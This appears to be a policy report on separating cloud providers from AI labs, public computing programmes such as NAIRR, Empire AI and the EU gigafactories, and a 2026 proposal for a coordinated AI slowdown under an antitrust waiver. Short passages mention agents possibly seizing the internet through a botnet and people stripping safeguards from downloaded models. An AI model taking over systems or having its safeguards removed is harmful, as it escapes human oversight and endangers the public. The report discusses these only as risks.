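Their alternatives to a lawsuit come from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. The squeeze example shows why they would combine several of these alternatives.

| Rule | Price of computing | What happens when the AI service sells for $90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Provider's cost is $60; outside labs pay $100 | Provider gains $10; an outside lab loses $30 |
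| Equal prices only | $100 for every lab | Provider's lab loses $30 on paper, its cloud gains $40, and the company still gains $10; an outside lab loses $30 |
| Separate ownership only | Still $100 | Every lab loses $30, so either the service rises to $120 or computing gets cheaper |
| Separate ownership and a regulated price | $70 for every lab | Cloud company gains $10; every lab breaks even |

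An equal-price rule does little here because a cloud provider that charges its own AI business is paying itself. Narechania and Sitaraman regard nondiscrimination rules as second best for a related reason. To detect favouritism, officials would have to monitor prices, waiting times and service quality, whereas under separation they would only have to check ownership.

But an independent cloud company could still favour one lab over another or charge too much. The two scholars would therefore add a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, with published prices, and possibly rate regulation, in which officials set a price that allows a reasonable return on investment. Rate regulation brings back the information problem. A regulator that mistakenly thought the computing cost $45 and set the price at $55 would give the company a reason to stop building data centres.

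Interoperability rules would make it easier for developers to switch cloud providers. Switching phone companies became much easier when the companies had to let customers keep their numbers. Similarly, a common software interface could let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Some obstacles would remain, such as the time it takes to move a very large dataset.

Narechania and Sitaraman decline to recommend separating chips from cloud computing "at this time". Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, and a chip may work better when the same company designs the data centre around it. Forcing the cloud companies out of the chip business could strengthen Nvidia's monopoly, the biggest in the supply chain. In the meantime, Narechania and Sitaraman would rely on access rules, interoperability or a public cloud to limit abuses.

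### Other versions of the remedy

The Open Markets Institute's argument begins with how much else depends on the cloud. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) observe that people now use it to see doctors, file taxes and claim benefits. The institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (May 2025) sets out a plan for its earlier call to make the cloud a public utility. A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test cloud companies and require interoperability and fair access. The Nation (2025) reports that the plan also includes regulated rates.

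The largest technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses, which would become independent. The institute wants to stop cloud providers from favouring their own services, and to stop companies from using other products, such as operating systems, to push customers into their clouds.

In the institute's 2024 roadmap with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, von Thun and Hanley go further than Narechania and Sitaraman. They suggest that governments could also separate AI models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing. Under all three rules, Google could not own both Gemini and Android, or both its AI chips and its cloud business. Von Thun and Hanley prefer forced sales because companies evade promises about conduct. In 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise to offer users a choice of browsers.

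The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* calls for bright-line rules, which forbid a practice outright so that enforcers don't have to prove harm case by case. It lists possible separations, including barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) and making Big Tech companies sell their cloud businesses.

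Those two remedies would have different effects. If Amazon sold its cloud business but the new company kept the Nova models, that company would still compete with the labs that rent its computers. Barring cloud companies from making models would remove that conflict, even if Amazon kept both its cloud and retail businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman's separation would do the same. The institute's plan would need an added rule to stop a newly independent cloud company from building its own models.

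AI Now also suggests keeping chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would rule out Nvidia's stake in Anthropic. Another of its proposals would keep foundation model developers out of other AI markets. Depending on which markets count, OpenAI might have to choose between developing models and offering ChatGPT.

### Railways, banks and telephone companies

Structural separation was common in American regulation until the 1970s. The Hepburn Act of 1906 forbade railways to carry most goods that they had produced or owned. A railway with its own coal mine could otherwise charge rival mines more or delay their shipments. A cloud provider that builds AI models could similarly charge rival developers more or delay their access to computing power.

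The railway rule also shows how a separation can fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* that a railway could carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares. Any modern version would have to deal with Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic, which give them an interest in the lab without formal control.

Banking is the closest precedent for the circular deals between cloud providers and labs. Congress limited national banks to the business of banking in 1863, separated them from most securities dealing in 1933, and in 1956 restricted what else a bank's parent company could own. A bank that owns a borrower has a reason to lend to it on easy terms and to turn away the borrower's competitors. A cloud provider with shares in a lab has a similar reason to supply that lab first. But bank regulation also protects depositors, and cloud customers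 have no equivalent of a deposit to lose.

Narechania and Sitaraman say internet businesses grew partly because rules kept communications networks separate from the services running on them and required equal treatment. But one remedy against AT&T succeeded without separation. Khan (2024), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, recalls that a 1956 settlement left the company in one piece and made it license its existing patents free of charge. Research found that young and small companies then built on its inventions. An access rule can work for patents, which any number of companies can use at once, but data centres have limited capacity, so when they fill up, a provider has to decide which customers go without.

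Khan set out the general theory in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2019). *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) summarises her six reasons for separation: it removes conflicts of interest, stops a company from using profits in one market to take over another, makes the system more resilient, promotes diversity, limits concentrated power, and is easier to administer than rules about conduct. Only some of these reasons are about competition in the narrow sense. Someone who accepts the school's political aims could therefore favour separation even if it raised prices slightly, unlike someone who judges policy by consumer welfare.

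### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to sell

Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman heads. His report includes a sample bill, so readers can see what separation would mean for particular companies.

The bill covers any company that sells computing infrastructure or the platform tools for running software on it. After 12 months, such a company could not own or control a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software sold as an online service. It could still use AI to improve its own operations. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

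| Company | Could stay with the cloud business | Would need a different owner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Rented computing and storage, AI chips | Gemini, Search, online office software |
| Microsoft | Rented computing and storage, AI chips | AI models, Bing, online Office |
| Amazon | Rented computing and storage, AI chips | Nova models, Kiro and Quick agents, the AI-assisted online shop |

Each parent company would probably sell its cloud business or spin it off to shareholders, because the alternative is to sell almost everything else.

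The bill counts a 25% share of a company's stock, profits, assets or board appointments as control. Microsoft's stake of about 24% in OpenAI falls just short, as do Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. But the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Several rights that FTC staff found in the partnerships would fit that definition. This closes much of the loophole that the 1909 railway decision opened. Microsoft could still keep its OpenAI shares if it no longer owned a cloud business.

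Read literally, the text would also stop a cloud company from selling other developers' models. Anthropic relies heavily on sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a rule meant to protect labs could cut Anthropic off from an important sales channel. Ramzanali wants an agency to help decide which products to separate, and the agency would need to settle this question early. It could let a cloud company list outside models at equal fees, but the company would once again be able to see which models sell.

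Labs that build their own data centres would be largely unaffected. The bill exempts fully private clouds, meaning computers that a company runs only for itself, and Ramzanali gives Meta's data centres as an example. OpenAI or Anthropic could also build private clouds. He accepts that the exemption leaves some vertical integration in place. It also favours the richest labs, because a start-up can't afford a private cloud.

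Google could use the same exemption. It might keep the data centres that train Gemini and sell only those that serve outside customers. Google would still have computing at cost for Gemini, and the new cloud company might start with the older half of the equipment. A serious bill would need rules for dividing the assets.

The exemption ends when a company rents computing to others. SpaceX, which sells cloud services and owns an AI lab, would have to give up one of the two businesses. Any lab that wanted to rent out spare capacity would face the same choice. Ramzanali sets no minimum size because he thinks small businesses don't participate meaningfully in the cloud market and newcomers should meet the same standards. But this would restrict some of the few companies entering the market to compete with the big three. The Open Markets Institute's proposal avoids this problem by targeting dominant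 companies.

### Whether separation would make AI safer

Supporters say separation would improve safety by reducing conflicts of interest and single points of failure. The conflict-of-interest argument is strongest where governments want cloud companies to check on their customers. California's failed SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to question customers that were also their competitors. An independent cloud company could ask the same questions without learning a rival's secrets.

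Ramzanali's bill, the most detailed separation proposal, makes little use of this advantage. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report the training of large AI models. The bill would require the identity checks but drop the reports on training, which are the part of the proposed rule most relevant to frontier models. Civil society groups had criticised those reports as impractical and unrelated to any proven risk.

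Separation would do less to reduce pressure to release a model early, such as the launch terms FTC staff found in at least one partnership. An independent cloud company would own no part of the lab, but would still earn more as customers used more computing and could still want the newest model first. If Microsoft kept its OpenAI shares, it would still have the same financial reason to want quick releases.

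The argument about single points of failure concerns the number of suppliers. Ramzanali notes that cloud outages have already grounded flights and halted government services, and Narechania and Sitaraman add that customers could not easily restart their systems on another cloud. But if Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sold their cloud business, there would still be three large clouds serving the same customers from the same data centers.

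Interoperability would help more than separate ownership, because customers could move to another provider during an outage. The stress tests that the Open Markets Institute proposes would also help more. The institute cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a warning, but separate ownership of the cloud would not have prevented it, because it began when a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an independent security company, crashed Windows computers around the world.

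Separation might make it easier for new developers to enter the market, and so reduce the danger that a flaw in one dominant model spreads to everything built on it. But people disagree about whether more competition makes labs more or less careful.

### Lost efficiencies and lost capital

Critics of separation can point to the third row of the pricing table, where customers paid $90 while one company owned both businesses. After separation, the labs must charge at least $120 unless the cloud company cuts its price. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each company adds its own profit margin. Competition among cloud providers or rate regulation could bring the price down, but separation alone might leave customers worse off.

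Separation would also lose some technical benefits. Narechania and Sitaraman are cautious about separating chips from the cloud because there are benefits to tailoring chips to the work they do. Those benefits are also a reason against separating the cloud from models. But contracts can replace some of what common ownership provides. Anthropic, for example, became a leading lab while renting computing from companies that do not control it.

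The two scholars reply that integration itself reduces innovation. In 2019 Amazon introduced a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product from a smaller company. They argue that investors avoid businesses a cloud provider might copy or crush. Venture capitalists call this area the "kill zone", and economists have modeled how this could happen. So far, the prediction has not held up well for AI models, since investors have put enormous sums into labs that compete with Google. The concern may apply better to small application companies.

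The other practical worry is how an independent cloud company would pay for data centres. The cloud accounts for most of Amazon's capital spending, and a separate company would have no online shop or advertising business to help fund it. Ramzanali answers that shareholders wouldn't lose, because they would exchange one asset for another. Stock markets often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers avoid a cloud that belongs to a competitor.

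That answers a complaint about shareholders' wealth more than one about financing. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, offers better evidence. It notes that telecommunications companies rushed to build networks in the 1990s while internet start-ups formed a separate industry. Independent infrastructure companies can evidently raise large sums, though many of those networks lay unused after the crash.

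Khan sees ending subsidies between business lines as one purpose of separation. If advertising profits let Google sell computing below cost, a rival without an advertising business cannot match its prices, however efficient that rival is. Governments that want data centres built as fast as possible will see those subsidies as an advantage, so the disagreement is partly about how fast AI should grow.

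### China and the "national champions" argument

The most influential objection in Washington is that breaking up American companies would help China. This is an argument for national champions, large domestic companies that a government protects so that they can win abroad. Khan (2024) answered it in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, delivered at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 13 March 2024. She was defending competition policy generally and did not propose separating cloud computing from AI models.

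Khan argued that relying on one company is dangerous. In 2021 an explosion destroyed the only plant in North America that made black powder, which the military uses in shells and missiles. She also argued that protecting companies makes them worse at innovating. In the 1970s the United States sued IBM and AT&T while Europe and Japan protected their national champions, and the American industry went on to produce the personal computer.

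Her main example was Boeing, which became the only American maker of large commercial aircraft when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Khan said it then spent less on research than its rival Airbus, cut its skilled workforce and let quality fall. It also did not reliably serve American interests. While buying McDonnell Douglas, Boeing held a board meeting in Beijing and lobbied Congress to end its yearly review of China's trading rights. Khan thought the largest technology companies might be no more dependable, because several wanted greater access to the Chinese market.

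The Lexington Institute's *LexNext Innovation Examiner* (2024) called Khan's failure to acknowledge the global competition facing leading American companies "a glaring omission". It also objected that the FTC under her had helped the European Commission penalise them. The first complaint is overstated, since Khan discussed Airbus, the old European and Japanese champions, and China. But she did not show that smaller or divided companies would keep up with Chinese ones.

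Boeing is also an imperfect comparison, because it bought its only domestic competitor, whereas the United States has three large cloud providers and several leading AI labs. Airbus is a further problem for her argument, because European governments created and supported it as a champion and it has done very well against Boeing.

Her better AI example was Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned after the FTC sued in 2021. Both companies prospered separately, which undermines the idea that American technology needs mergers to stay ahead. But blocking a merger is much less disruptive than breaking up an existing company.

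DeepSeek gave both sides new evidence. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes the small Chinese company's success as a surprise to American giants that had spent far more. That success supports Khan's view that breakthroughs often come from outsiders, but it also shows that the American lead is small enough that a badly managed break-up could threaten it. Some Chinese competitors are also integrated, including Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models.

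The answer probably depends on how the companies are separated. A working data centre can change owners without switching off any chips. But years of litigation over which company gets which engineers, contracts and buildings could delay new data centres, and Ramzanali's 12-month deadline leaves little time to settle those questions.

### Where the proposal stood in December 2026

No American statute or court order requires a cloud provider to give up its AI models. Congress did not pass the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest, or a 2023 Senate bill that would have set up an agency with similar powers. Ramzanali thinks both would probably have applied to the three big cloud providers, after a decision about each company. The frontier safety bills of 2026 regulate how developers behave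 and do not address ownership.

Khan's FTC did not adopt the idea either. According to Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan*, she asked at the Carnegie event, without giving an answer, whether antitrust would be enough to restrain market power in AI or whether the country needed the kind of tools it had used for infrastructure.

Courts have been reluctant to order break-ups even after finding a violation. In September 2025 the federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search declined to make it sell the Chrome browser. An enforcer seeking to force the sale of a cloud business would first have to prove a violation in a market with three large competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether separation should come from a statute, an agency's rules or the older common law on carriers. Each route would require lawmakers, officials or judges to go well beyond what they have done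 so far.

The source of concentrated power may also be shifting from cloud computing to AI agents. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. A lab that owned no public cloud could be one of those companies, and separating cloud computing from AI models would not restrain it.

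## Public computing capacity as an alternative to private clouds

Public compute is computing capacity for AI that government owns, funds or allocates. It would add new data centres, whereas structural separation would change who owns the existing ones. It requires no lawsuit or forced sale, and several governments have already started work on it.

### What a public cloud is supposed to do

Narechania and Sitaraman define a public option as something government provides, usually at a set price, alongside private sellers. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google charged too much or treated customers badly, researchers and small companies could switch to the public service, and the threat of losing them would discourage the three companies from doing either. Private competition should also keep the public service efficient. They cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's rubbish collectors became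 more productive after private firms began competing with them. They expect a public cloud to increase competition only "marginally".

The Open Markets Institute made the same request in March 2025, in its submission to the White House science office. It argued that nobody can reduce the power of the cloud companies unless customers have a workable alternative, and that government has to pay for one because those companies behave anticompetitively. It wanted both central machines, such as the Energy Department's supercomputers, and networks of smaller facilities, with priority for start-ups, small firms, researchers and universities. The institute also asked for public investment in open-source models, which would help users who can't afford to train their own.

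A public cloud needs far less capacity to give some customers an alternative than to push down private clouds' prices. Suppose customers want 100,000 chips, and private clouds charge $4 an hour for chips that cost them $2 an hour to run. A public cloud offers 1,000 chips at $2.50. Its users save $1.50 an hour per chip, but it soon fills up and everyone else still pays $4. With 30,000 chips, it could take 30% of the business, and private clouds would have a reason to cut their prices. If chips are scarce, though, the public cloud may just be buying chips that private clouds would have bought, so total supply stays the same.

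Small labs do seem to need an alternative to private clouds. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays an October 2026 Politico report, says small labs struggle to get capacity for advanced research, while large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest labs. Preferring large customers is different from favouring a lab that the provider partly owns, but a small lab has trouble renting chips either way.

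### What the United States had built by late 2026

The main federal programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it has supported more than 800 research projects. It combines federal supercomputers with contributions from over 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

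The centre's budget of $35 million over five years pays for coordination, training and user support, not chips. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide for grant applicants, puts the programme's total capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public cloud in California, equates that to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and considers it too little for the country's researchers.

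Academics, non-profits and government agencies can apply to NAIRR with a three-page request. Start-ups can too, but only if they hold federal grants. Every project must publish its results, so a company that wants to keep its model secret will get little from the programme.

NSF is also paying for Horizon, a supercomputer at the University of Texas. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts the facility's total cost at $457 million. The project had received $247 million of that by February 2026, according to The Daily Texan (2026). Granted reports that a NAIRR partnership with the facility offers selected teams thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

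California has a law for a public cloud, CalCompute, but has not built it. CalCompute was part of SB 1047, and Wiener put it into SB 53 after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. Between the two bills, the Santa Monica Daily Press opinion article *If California actually wants to lead on AI* made the anti-monopoly case for CalCompute. It compared computing power to a highway system and argued that a public network should operate alongside private providers and serve entrepreneurs as well as researchers.

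The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably at the University of California. A 14-member consortium of academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would first report on its cost, its governance and who may use it. The report is due on 1 January 2027, but the section takes effect only when the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition's website records no appropriation, and the official register entry, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists a due date but no report. One outside group has sought donations through the funding site Manifund to write the report itself.

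Californian campuses have meanwhile built something close to the distributed network the Open Markets Institute wanted. The system, called CENIC AIR, had 1,044 graphics processors at more than 20 campuses by March 2026 (SDSC, 2026). Each campus owns its equipment, while SDSC and the organisation that runs the state's academic fibre network operate the system.

The campuses mostly use these chips to run models that others have trained. The community colleges are asking the state for $21 million to expand their AI network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). At UC San Diego, which has the most advanced system, the head of AI strategy says freely downloadable models are adequate for most users, though heavy users may need commercial ones. Even so, the University of California announced another ChatGPT deal in November 2026,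 and California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million through 2029.

New York has built a dedicated cluster, Empire AI, with more than $500 million in public and private backing. Up to $340 million of that is state capital funding, according to the Central New York Business Journal. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lists 192 H100 and H200 chips in the first system, Alpha, which began operating in October 2024. The second, Beta, has 288 newer B200 chips. It cost $40 million and was fully running by August 2026, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Hochul broke ground in November on a much larger permanent centre, which is expected to be finished in early 2028.

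Empire AI is useful to university groups, but start-ups can't buy time on it because only researchers at its ten member institutions have access. An hour on an Alpha chip costs these researchers $0.50, and Columbia pays half of that for its own staff. A new Columbia project can ask for up to 2,000 chip-hours at first, which would cost $1,000 before Columbia's subsidy, compared with $5,000 at $2.50 an hour. At the chip speed assumed earlier for training costs, that time provides 2.9 × 10^21 operations, enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens.

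### Europe's planned gigafactories

The European Union's plan is closer to the scale of the industry. The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", for about €30 billion in total. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and private investors the rest. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, runs the tender. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary briefing from June, described four medium-sized projects, each with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s at first and 75,000 later. Three large ones would start at 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000.

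Industry-led groups would build and run the AI gigafactories. Governments would buy computing time on them and pass it on to users, so the plan is partly a public option and partly a large public contract. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) promises access for companies, researchers and public authorities in participating countries, with a focus on start-ups and smaller firms.

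None of the gigafactories exists yet. Bids for the large projects were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to settle their budgets. Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so some sites may not open until the second half of 2028. In the meantime, the EU has 19 smaller "AI factories", which offer free support to start-ups and small firms.

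Most of the public money is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that in the first phase the EU will contribute up to €100 million to each medium-sized project and €200 million to each large one, for a total of €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2035 budget, and national governments are supposed to match both sums. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, likewise counts only about €1 billion as committed.

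### How much of a frontier model each could train

At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. A $1 billion run, which is roughly what the largest runs cost in 2024, would take 400 million H100-hours. The table shows what each programme could do in a year if it stopped all its other work.

| Programme | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Chip-hours a year | Share of a 10^26 run | Share of a $1 billion run |
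|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None built | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empire AI, Alpha and Beta | About 770 | 6.3 million | 9% | 1.6% |
| NAIRR | About 5,000 | 44 million | 63% | 11% |
| Medium gigafactory, first phase (planned) | 25,000 | 219 million | 3.2 runs | 55% |
| Large gigafactory, full size (planned) | 100,000 | 876 million | 12.6 runs | 2.2 runs |

Empire AI would need 11 years to train one model at the threshold in the state safety laws. Even the figure for NAIRR is generous, because its chips are spread across many sites, and a large training run needs chips that are close together and linked by very fast connections.

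A private data centre with 100,000 H100s would have 20 times NAIRR's capacity and about 130 times Empire AI's. The largest companies have far more than one such site. According to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each bought hundreds of thousands or even millions of AI chips, while the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects company-wide in 2026, or about $550 million a day, which is more than the $457 million cost of the Texas facility. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* notes that big American technology companies planned to spend over $600 billion on data centres in 2026, about 20 times the entire European package.

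The gigafactories could train frontier models, but private customers would get much of the computing time. In the first phase, the EU and national governments together could spend €200 million on time at a medium-sized site. At €2.50 per chip-hour, that would buy 80 million chip-hours, slightly more than one training run at the 10^26 threshold requires. The price may be lower, since bidders will compete on it.

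None of the American programmes is likely to hold down cloud prices, because they are small and mostly exclude the commercial customers whose departure would matter to Amazon. They are more useful for giving academics an alternative to private clouds. Of the plans covered here, only Europe's could test the claim about prices, and it can't do so until its sites open.

### Public money and private suppliers

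Public compute can also strengthen the companies whose power it is meant to limit. Narechania and Sitaraman warned that NAIRR might become a contract for buying services from the cloud oligopoly, and they wanted it to be a "true public option". In practice, NAIRR combines government machines with private contributions. Beta uses Nvidia chips, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories.

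Renting computing capacity leaves the government more dependent on its supplier than buying chips does. If it rents from Amazon, Amazon keeps the equipment, sets the next price and can end the service, whereas Nvidia is paid once for its chips and has no say over who uses them. CalCompute's requirement for a fully owned platform would therefore keep the platform out of the hyperscalers' control, but it would not reduce Nvidia's dominance and would slightly increase demand for its products.

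The European tender partly answers this objection. It scores chips by performance, so a bidder can offer AMD or Google processors, and it encourages European hardware in the second phase. But the June briefing also allowed international hyperscalers to be "anchor customers", large buyers whose early commitments help finance a site, and to keep operational control of the capacity they use. This is in some tension with the aims of the companies the sites are meant to help. European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories because they should keep European businesses from depending solely on foreign providers. Operators that buy American chips will also have to obey American restrictions on how those chips are used.

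### Chips that age faster than public budgets

An AI chip loses most of its economic value within a few years, whereas a road lasts for decades. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a chip bought today will cost 5.7 times as much per operation as a new one bought in five years. Empire AI shows how quickly chips improve. Its Beta system has about three times as many chips as the original Alpha system, but Hochul's office credits it with 11 times the training capacity.

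Governments tend to pay for computers with one large grant, whereas Amazon replaces its equipment continuously. Delays add to this disadvantage, because a machine can be out of date before it starts running. In August 2026 Hochul's office expected Empire AI's permanent centre by the end of 2027, but by November the date had moved to early 2028.

Buying computing time instead of machines shifts some of this risk to the operators. The gigafactories' operators will own the chips, and the EU can revise the technology and prices before the second phase. But governments give up the ownership that protects a public cloud from its suppliers. Old machines remain useful for work that doesn't need the newest chips. PSC's *Bridges-2* reports that NSF paid just under $4 million to keep the Pittsburgh supercomputer running for two more years, until September 2027. The machine has served more than 1,500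 projects.

### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

Cheaper computing might let more people build or modify a dangerous model. The American programmes are too small for frontier training, but someone could still use them to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. That is also cheap to do on a rented private chip, so closing public clusters would hardly slow anyone down.

The gigafactories are different because the EU wants them to support frontier training. A site with 25,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in under 12 days. The developer would have the same legal duties as on a private cloud. EuroHPC also plans to limit access to users from "like-minded" countries, screen them for security risks and require its own approval for high-risk foreign users. These checks are mainly about who the user is, so they would catch a hostile government's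 front company more reliably than a careless European start-up.

A public operator can go further by asking what a project is for before it allocates computing time, and NAIRR already requires a project description. A public operator also has no AI product of its own to protect, unlike the cloud providers that SB 1047 would have required to question their customers. NAIRR's rule that results must be open suits most science better than research into dangerous capabilities, where publishing a method may be the main risk. A programme that funded such research would need secure machines and an exception to that rule.

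Letting a government choose which projects can use a public cloud is also risky. The Open Markets Institute objects that private clouds can cut off anyone they like, and one of its examples is Amazon's decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks after pressure from a US senator. A government that ran the cloud could cut off users directly, without having to pressure a company. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and government, which would make it harder for one official to exclude a project. Empire AI's consortium of universities and research institutes is fairly close to that model.

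Safety research may be the best use for capacity of this size. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit lab EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer. Her lab wanted to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. Commercial frontier models were too closed for the experiment, so EleutherAI trained its own from scratch with grants and donated cloud services. A public cluster could support many projects like this without the permission of a company whose products the results might discredit.

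Results from small models may not carry over to the most capable ones, and chips alone don't give a researcher access to Claude's or GPT's weights. Testing those models independently requires the lab's cooperation or a law that compels it.

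## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver to slow AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading AI labs slow down together. He said parts of the plan would need government support, possibly including an antitrust waiver, which is official permission for competitors to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The anti-monopoly school wants governments to restrain these labs, but it has also spent a decade trying to strengthen antitrust law, and a waiver would be an exception to that law.

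### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objects that he never explained how he reached that forecast.

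He did not want to stop training. He thought that when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Outside organisations such as METR would get permanent access to a lab, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and called on governments to require it of other labs. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements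 with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The coordination among labs is the part that might need a waiver. It would amount to a pacing agreement, in which labs limit how fast they develop more capable models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how one might work. Labs could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A footnote in his essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

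Accounts of the request's scope differ considerably. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) was reporting in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covers only discussion is much narrower than one that also covers agreements, because labs could lawfully discuss a limit and still break the law by adopting it.

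Amodei preferred regulation to the waiver. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate.

### Where Altman, Musk and Hassabis stood

Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed what Miller calls "variations" of the proposal. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

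Altman disagreed with Amodei about the law. Two days after the essay appeared, he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said there were many precedents for this, such as the airline industry, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

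The airline comparison partly supports OpenAI's view. Airlines can tell each other about a faulty part without flying less. But an agreement to fly less, even for safety, would limit what customers can buy. OpenAI could therefore be right that safety talks need no waiver, and Amodei could also be right that a pacing agreement might need one.

President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's plan for coordination among labs depended on government support, so Trump's opposition was at least as large an obstacle as antitrust law.

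### Why a slowdown is different from a warning

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to forbid only unreasonable restraints. In a typical case, they ask whether separate companies made an agreement, what it restricts, and whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

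A lab that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply and the lab does not need permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and work on its next model. Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

If there is an agreement, courts usually weigh its good and bad effects under a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the reasons for it. Price-fixing is the best-known example. An agreement among competitors simply to limit output is another, because it nearly always leaves customers worse off.

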